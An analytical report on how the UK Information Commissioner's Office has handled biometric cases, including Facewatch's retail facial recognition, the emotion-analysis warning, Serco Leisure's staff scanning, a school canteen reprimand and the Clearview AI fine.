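The ICO was already investigating. On 9 February 2022, five months before the complaint, it had told Facewatch that it was breaking data protection law. In its closing letter a year later, the ICO (2023) recalled that it had accepted crime prevention as a legitimate interest, and that the law allowed the use of biometric data for it. But Facewatch had failed to balance that interest against people's rights. The ICO listed breaches on eight points:

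- lawfulness, fairness and transparency
- purpose limitation
- how long the company kept data
- lawful basis
- special category data
- criminal offence data
- the rights of children
- the condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

Facewatch had a legitimate aim, but it had failed most other parts of the 2021 test. The company sent the ICO more information in March and November 2022, and on 28 March 2023 the ICO closed the case without regulatory action. The ICO recommended regular audits and reviews, and warned that it might reopen the case if it learned of further incidents.

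Stephen Bonner, a deputy commissioner, explained in the ICO's *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime* (2023) that Facewatch had agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences. It had also appointed a data protection officer and would keep vulnerable people off the watchlist. Bonner acknowledged that some improvements were still under way.

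Bonner did not explain why the balance between crime prevention and shoppers' rights now favoured Facewatch. He wrote that the ICO was satisfied that the company had a legitimate purpose, but the ICO had never disputed that. The closing letter contains a longer list of changes that might explain the decision, but the ICO blacked out the list before releasing the letter under freedom of information law.

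Facewatch then claimed that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with UK data protection law. The trade press repeated this, and Police Professional's *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO* extended the claim to retailers' use of LFR in general. On 16 May 2023 the ICO wrote to Facewatch that its statements were misleading, because the decision covered only certain aspects of Facewatch's work at one point in time. Facewatch apologised within minutes, and by the next day it had removed the wording and the ICO's logo. The ICO also added to Bonner's article that the decision was "not a blanket approval" of Facewatch or of LFR.

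### The Home Office's contacts with the ICO

The Home Office was asking about the case while the ICO was finishing it. Chris Philp, then the policing minister, and Home Office officials met Facewatch in March 2023. Big Brother Watch obtained the minutes, and The Independent's *Home Office 'agreed to lobby for facial recognition use'* reported that officials had agreed to draft a letter to the ICO about the effects of retail crime. According to the minutes, Philp told Facewatch that the ICO was independent and that he could not try to change its rulings.

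Emails the ICO later released show that a Home Office official asked ICO staff on 28 February whether the ICO's position on Facewatch had changed, and chased them for an answer on 6 March. On 10 March the official wrote that Philp thought it would be inappropriate to intervene, but that he would write to Edwards about how seriously the government took retail crime. If the ICO was about to do something "in Facewatch's favour", the official added, "I should be able to head that off". A week later an ICO director replied that an outcome was imminent but that she could not give details.

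Big Brother Watch said the emails appeared to show that Philp had intervened in the investigation. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office accused of lobbying for Facewatch* reports that the ICO denied the Home Office had influenced it, and that the Home Office said Philp had not tried to. The ICO (2023) said in response to a freedom of information request that it had never received a formal letter from the Home Office about Facewatch, but that they had discussed the company informally. In another response, the ICO (2023) disclosed that Edwards himself had decided to close the case. It withheld its notes of meetings with the Home Office at which Facewatch was discussed.

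The ICO therefore knew that a quick decision in the company's favour might spare it a letter from a minister. This was uncomfortable for an independent regulator, but it does not prove the contacts changed the result. The case was more than a year old by then, and internal emails show ICO staff preparing to brief Edwards on high-priority cases in December 2022, before these exchanges. The withheld notes would be better evidence of what the Home Office asked for.

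### Was the ICO too lenient?

Big Brother Watch (2023) accused the ICO of "notable leniency". In an earlier statement, Big Brother Watch (2023) said that Spain's data protection regulator had fined a supermarket chain €2.5 million for using LFR in its stores. The regulator found that the chain had no lawful basis and that the scanning was neither necessary nor proportionate. Denham noted in her Opinion that the Dutch regulator had also formally warned a supermarket in 2020.

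All three regulators worked from nearly the same GDPR text, but Article 9 leaves some of the rules to national law. Britain's 2018 Act includes a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, so a British shop may have a legal route that a shop elsewhere lacks. This difference explains why the ICO could accept LFR in principle, but not why it imposed no penalty, since it had found that Facewatch breached that condition.

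The ICO's defence is that Facewatch cooperated by answering its questions and changing its system. Regulators often prefer fixing a problem to punishing it, and a fine could have led to years of appeals. But the ICO could have issued a reprimand, or used an enforcement notice to make the changes binding. Instead, it trusted Facewatch to finish the work, and the public could not check most of what the company had promised.

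### Facial recognition in shops since 2023

Retail use has grown since the case closed. In 2023 Facewatch had cameras in nearly 400 shops. SmarterArticles reports that by late 2026 Sainsbury's alone was expanding the system from 55 stores to more than 200. 5 Essex's *The Data Brief* reports that Asda has tested live facial recognition in five stores in Greater Manchester, and that Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about the trial in May 2025.

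The ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) quotes an estimate by the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, that shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 incidents of violence against staff each year. Sainsbury's says that logged incidents fell by 46% with Facewatch, and Facewatch has claimed that its system can cut theft by at least 35% in the first year. Both companies have an interest in the technology, and their figures would be more convincing alongside results from similar shops without cameras.

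The ICO has encouraged retailers to use data to fight crime while repeating that conditions apply. Mathieson (2023), in *How data protection law can help retailers tackle shoplifting*, wrote for the ICO that shops could share images to prevent or detect crime if this was necessary and proportionate. In April 2025 the ICO told journalists that retailers have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition against crimes such as shoplifting, and that the law allows them to benefit from it (Biometric Update, *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*). This was not a new position, since the ICO had accepted the same interest in its 2022 letter to Facewatch. A retailer with a legitimate interest still has to pass the rest of the test.

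Several shoppers have since suffered from mistakes. In April 2025 staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75. On the visit in question he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. The ICO opened an investigation, according to *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026). At a Sainsbury's in south London, the facial recognition system alerted staff to one person, but they threw out another, Warren Rajah.

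Facewatch, which advertises 99.98% accuracy, blamed human error in both cases. Even perfect matching would not have helped either man, because Long was on the watchlist due to a false accusation and staff approached Rajah although the alert was about someone else. Denham had addressed both risks in 2021, when she told organisations to keep watchlists accurate and set clear procedures for what happens after a match.

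She had also promised a proactive audit of LFR systems in use. By August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*), but it does not appear to have published an audit of a retailer. Its scrutiny of shops has depended heavily on complaints, and people can't easily complain if they don't know they are on a watchlist.

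The consequences of a wrong entry could soon be greater. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Facewatch was planning to alert police about four seconds after a camera matched certain people on its list. In October it began testing Facewatch Live, which sends police files containing incident reports and CCTV images. The company would not say which forces were taking part. In Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), Carlo called Facewatch's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system". The 2021 Opinion allows such cooperation, but the organisations must settle who is responsible for the data and tell the public who is using it and why. Telling the public who is using the data seems difficult while the forces remain unnamed.

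Tesco plans to use retrospective rather than live facial recognition across 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). The 2021 Opinion covers only live systems, so Tesco will have to look to the ICO's 2024 biometric guidance and the general law.

In July 2026, the ICO advised small retailers in *Using personal information to protect your business from crime* that they can use facial recognition if they meet its usual strict requirements. The shop must consider alternatives, decide case by case who goes on the watchlist, and complete a detailed data protection impact assessment. The ICO also describes a much simpler way to deal with a violent customer, which is to put a notice behind the counter, visible only to staff, with one photograph and a review date. A shop that wants live facial recognition would have to explain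 why a measure like this is not enough.

The advice does not say whether shops can use LFR under "recognised legitimate interest", the lawful basis that Parliament created in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO suggests this basis for sharing information about suspected offenders with colleagues, but for facial recognition it mentions only "an appropriate lawful basis". If shops can use the new basis for LFR, they will avoid the balancing test that Facewatch failed in 2022.

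## When did the ICO only warn, and when did it order an organisation to stop?

The ICO warned against emotion analysis in October 2022, but it does not appear to have taken formal action against anyone for using it. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and eight partner organisations to stop scanning their staff. There it had a named employer, a system it could examine and an obvious alternative, swipe cards. The 2022 warning addressed a whole market of products, many of which use data that the strictest rules do not cover.

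### The warning against emotion analysis

In its warning, the ICO listed the signals from which companies try to infer feelings: gaze, facial movements and expressions, gait, heartbeat and skin moisture. It also listed "sentiment analysis", which usually means judging mood from words or voice. Its two examples were wearable devices that monitor workers' physical health and software that registers students for exams by observing their posture, speech, eyes and head movements. Neither clearly involves emotion, since a wristband, for instance, can measure a worker's pulse without inferring their mood. Companies therefore could not easily tell from the examples which products the ICO had in mind.

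Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner who later defended the Facewatch decision, said of these technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the ICO had yet to see any emotion AI that satisfied data protection law. According to Silicon Republic's *UK watchdog warns against the use of 'immature' emotion analysis tech*, he also told The Guardian that the technologies did not seem to be backed by science. The ICO threatened to investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly or put vulnerable people at risk. Bonner did not call emotion analysis unlawful in every case. He accepted that it offered opportunities but thought the risks were greater for now.

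The ICO published two reports with the warning. *Biometrics: insight* (ICO, 2022) covers definitions and market trends, including rapid growth in patents on emotional analysis. In *Biometrics: foresight* (ICO, 2022), the ICO looked up to seven years ahead. It expected employers to start using behavioural analysis in job interviews within four or five years, and thought schools might later track pupils' reactions with cameras or brain sensors. It also saw possible benefits, for example in assistive devices for disabled people.

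For this research, the ICO had asked more than 60 organisations for their views and received 17 responses. Major stakeholders told it that emotional AI was too risky to interest them at the time. Academics and civil society groups expected companies to develop it anyway for profit.

### How strong was the evidence?

The ICO wrote in the foresight report that the science of analysing emotion was "highly debated". Many scholars and stakeholders doubted that algorithms could detect emotional cues accurately, particularly in ethnic minorities, people from non-European cultures and neurodivergent people. The ICO did not test any products itself or publish error rates for them.

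Psychologists have better evidence about faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that the way people express anger, fear or sadness varies substantially between cultures and situations, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. Someone may scowl from concentration, so software that correctly detects the scowl can still be wrong to infer anger.

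This supports "may not work yet" better than "or indeed ever". The review covered faces, not heartbeat or skin moisture, and a system that also took account of a person's circumstances might do better. The ICO did not explain why such a system would be bound to fail. In its 2025 AI and biometrics strategy, it called the science behind emotion recognition "highly contested", but the only source it cited for this in *Where we will focus* was its own foresight report.

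### Why it matters in law whether the technology works

Suppose an employer uses software to score job candidates' enthusiasm from their faces on video, and rejects those with low scores. Each score is personal data, so it has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Labelling it as a software estimate rather than a fact would be more honest, but would not justify rejecting someone because of an estimate that reveals little about them.

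The scoring also has to be fair, and it won't be if, for example, the software regularly misreads autistic candidates. The employer can't easily show that the scoring is necessary either, as most lawful bases require. In her 2021 Opinion on live facial recognition, Denham asked whether a measure helps to achieve its aim. If the scores have little to do with enthusiasm, they don't help the employer find enthusiastic staff, however badly it needs them. Relying on consent would avoid the necessity test but not the duties of accuracy and fairness.

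The employer might still avoid the extra rules on special category data, because it already knows who the candidates are and does not use the video to identify them. The ICO acknowledged this problem in the foresight report. Data about emotions may not even count as biometric data if it can't identify anyone. Some of it may count as health data, but the ICO did not specify where that category begins.

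The ICO considers emotion analysis "far more risky" than ordinary biometric identification. Yet an employer that tries to infer candidates' feelings may not need an Article 9 condition, while a gym that recognises members' faces at the turnstile does.

### What followed the warning

The ICO had promised guidance on biometric classification for the end of 2024, which could have explained how the law applies to such systems. In March 2024 the ICO (2024) was still planning a call for evidence. By May 2025 it had removed the plan from its web page on the 2023 consultation, and the page gave no reason. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) set out its priorities for the next 12 months, including a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents, but did not mention classification.

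In *Our plan of action*, part of its 2025 strategy, the ICO promised to "set a high bar" for AI systems that infer emotions or intentions from bodies or behaviour, monitor how organisations used them, and act if they caused harm. Nine months later, in its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), it reported no such action. The only work it listed under the same heading was a report on AI agents. In *What we have achieved so far on AI and biometrics*, it gave Clearview AI and Serco Leisure as examples of past biometrics enforcement, but neither case was about emotion.

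The warning may have discouraged some buyers, but there is no public evidence either way. In May 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the rules on biometric surveillance were fragmented and had significant gaps, Computer Weekly reported. Its analysis was mainly about police use of live facial recognition, but the institute also wanted legal clarity on systems that claim to detect emotions or truthfulness from a distance.

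### How Serco Leisure scanned its staff

The Serco case began in December 2019, when an ICO employee happened to notice facial recognition in use at a leisure centre that Serco managed. The ICO then opened an investigation. Serco Leisure runs leisure centres for community trusts and local authorities. It introduced biometric scanning in May 2017, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The ICO counted 2,283 people affected. All 38 centres in the case used facial recognition, and two also used fingerprints.

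The ICO issued nine enforcement notices, dated 19 February 2024, and announced them four days later. They went to Serco Leisure, Serco (Jersey) and seven community trusts, because Serco shared legal responsibility for the scanning at most of the centres. According to the ICO (2024), Serco Leisure was the sole controller at five centres, a joint controller with a trust at 32, and a joint controller with Serco (Jersey) at one. The ICO applied UK law to the Jersey centre because Serco (Jersey) ran the scanning jointly with a company established in the UK.

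According to the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024) to Serco (Jersey), the scanner photographed each new employee three times and created an encrypted biometric template, which it stored with the person's name and staff number. Whenever someone clocked in or out, it took a new image and compared it with the templates. If it found a match, it sent the staff number, time and location to a server belonging to the supplier, ShopWorks. It deleted the new image whether or not there was a match, and a manager approved the recorded hours each day.

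Some of this was good practice, but the ICO's objection was about whether Serco needed to scan its staff at all, not about security. In answer to a freedom of information request, the ICO (2024) confirmed that the notices did not mention security and that it had found no reports from Serco of breaches involving biometric data.

### Why the ICO rejected Serco's case

Serco told the ICO that employees had abused its earlier systems. Sign-in sheets were prone to error, and a minority of staff had falsified them. At one centre, employees had shared their swipe cards and left them in communal areas. Serco argued that only biometrics could eliminate "buddy punching", in which one employee clocks in for another. It claimed three legal grounds:

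| Legal ground | Serco's argument | ICO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract (Article 6) | It had to pay staff correctly for the hours they worked | It needed to record hours, but could do so with cards, fobs or sign-in sheets |
| Legitimate interests (Article 6) | Scanning helped it to pay the right wages and run the business | Scanning was not necessary, and Serco gave too little weight to the intrusion |
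| Employment law (Article 9) | The law required it to keep records of working time and pay wages properly | Serco identified the specific laws too late, had no appropriate policy document, and did not show that complying required biometrics |

Serco could have fixed some of these failures with better paperwork. It did not cite the Working Time Regulations 1998 and the Employment Rights Act 1996 until December 2023, more than six years after the scanning began. Even if it had cited them at the start and written the policy document, it would still have had to explain why it could not comply with them by using cards.

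Serco had little evidence on that point. It gave no figures for how many employees had cheated, and did not show why disciplining them would not have been enough. The ICO found that Serco had not shown that eliminating abuse altogether was necessary rather than just beneficial. It did not claim that cards were as hard to abuse as a face scan. An employer with records of widespread fraud, and of failed attempts to stop it, would have had a stronger argument.

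The scanning was also unfair because staff had no real way to refuse. In March 2020, after the ICO contacted it, Serco concluded in an assessment of its legitimate interests that "an opt out would be unsuitable". A year later it changed this to say it would consider an alternative for anyone who raised concerns. But its operating manual still said that staff who refused to enrol could face disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco offered a meeting with a ShopWorks representative and said the employee would have to use the system on returning to work. It had provided an alternative only once, for someone the scanner could not recognise.

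The ICO added that even a clearly explained right to object might not have solved the problem, because employees depend on their employer and may be afraid to object.

### The order and Serco's response

The ICO gave the nine organisations three months to stop using biometrics to check attendance, and barred them from introducing such checks at other sites. They also had to destroy any data they had no legal duty to keep, including data held by ShopWorks. The ICO imposed no fine, although the scanning had gone on for nearly seven years. It considered the breaches negligent rather than deliberate, because Serco seemed to have tried to comply but had misunderstood the law.

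Serco promised to comply fully. *Eight leisure operators issued warnings over the use of biometric data* (Hudson, 2024) quotes the company as saying it had introduced the technology "nearly five years ago", which is later than the 2017 date in the ICO's case. Serco said that it had wanted to make clocking in easier, staff had welcomed the system, and external lawyers had advised that it was allowed. Convenience is a weaker justification than preventing fraud, and under the 2024 guidance, using biometrics for convenience would have required explicit consent, which Serco had not relied on.

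Serco also pointed out that the ICO had known about the scanning for years. This criticism is fair, because the ICO took more than four years to go from one employee's observation to an order, and staff had to keep using the scanners in the meantime. The delay does not excuse Serco, which could have offered everyone a card as soon as the ICO began asking questions.

Liz Terry, editor of the trade magazine HCM, objected that the ICO had "singled out" Serco in its publicity although it had acted against several operators. She thought this especially unreasonable because the ICO made the announcement as it launched its new biometric guidance. The timing did help the ICO publicise its message, and Edwards said the action put industry "on notice". But the ICO named the other recipients in the same announcement, and it had good reason to name Serco Leisure first, because the company was a controller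 at all 38 centres and managed the staff there day to day.

### What other employers can still do

The Serco decision does not ban biometric attendance checks. DLA Piper thought that an employer might still justify them in an extreme case, if it had evidence that abuse was widespread and that less intrusive methods had failed. In *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, Slaughter and May concluded that the ICO sets a high bar for calling intrusive processing "necessary". The firm added that Spain's regulator had gone further, issuing guidance that effectively prohibits employers from using biometrics to log attendance.

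Explicit consent suits an employer that wants to save people from carrying a card. It is much less useful against fraud, because an employee who wants a colleague to clock in for them can choose the card. An employer trying to prevent fraud therefore has to rely on another condition and prove necessity, which Serco failed to do.

The ICO does not appear to have issued another order about staff biometrics since then. In its 2025 strategy, it prioritised the companies that build large AI models, automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and police facial recognition. It reported no new case on attendance scanning in its March 2026 update.

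### A reprimand for a school and a fine for Clearview AI

In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which had begun using facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023. The school, which had about 1,200 pupils, had not completed a data protection impact assessment first. It had sent parents a slip to return if they objected, and until November 2023 it treated silence as consent. Many pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, but the school had not asked them. The reprimand was milder than the ICO's order to Serco, even though most of those affected were children.

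Clearview AI, the face-search company, received the harshest penalty of the three, a £7.5 million fine in May 2022 on top of the order to delete its UK data. The First-tier Tribunal overturned both in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal held that the activities of Clearview, whose customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, fell outside the material scope of the GDPR, so the ICO had no power to act. The ICO won its appeal in October 2025, when the Upper Tribunal (2025) ruled that it did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the substance. Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police does not exempt a company from the UK GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court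 of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). When that hearing began, more than four years after the fine, no tribunal had decided whether the fine was justified.
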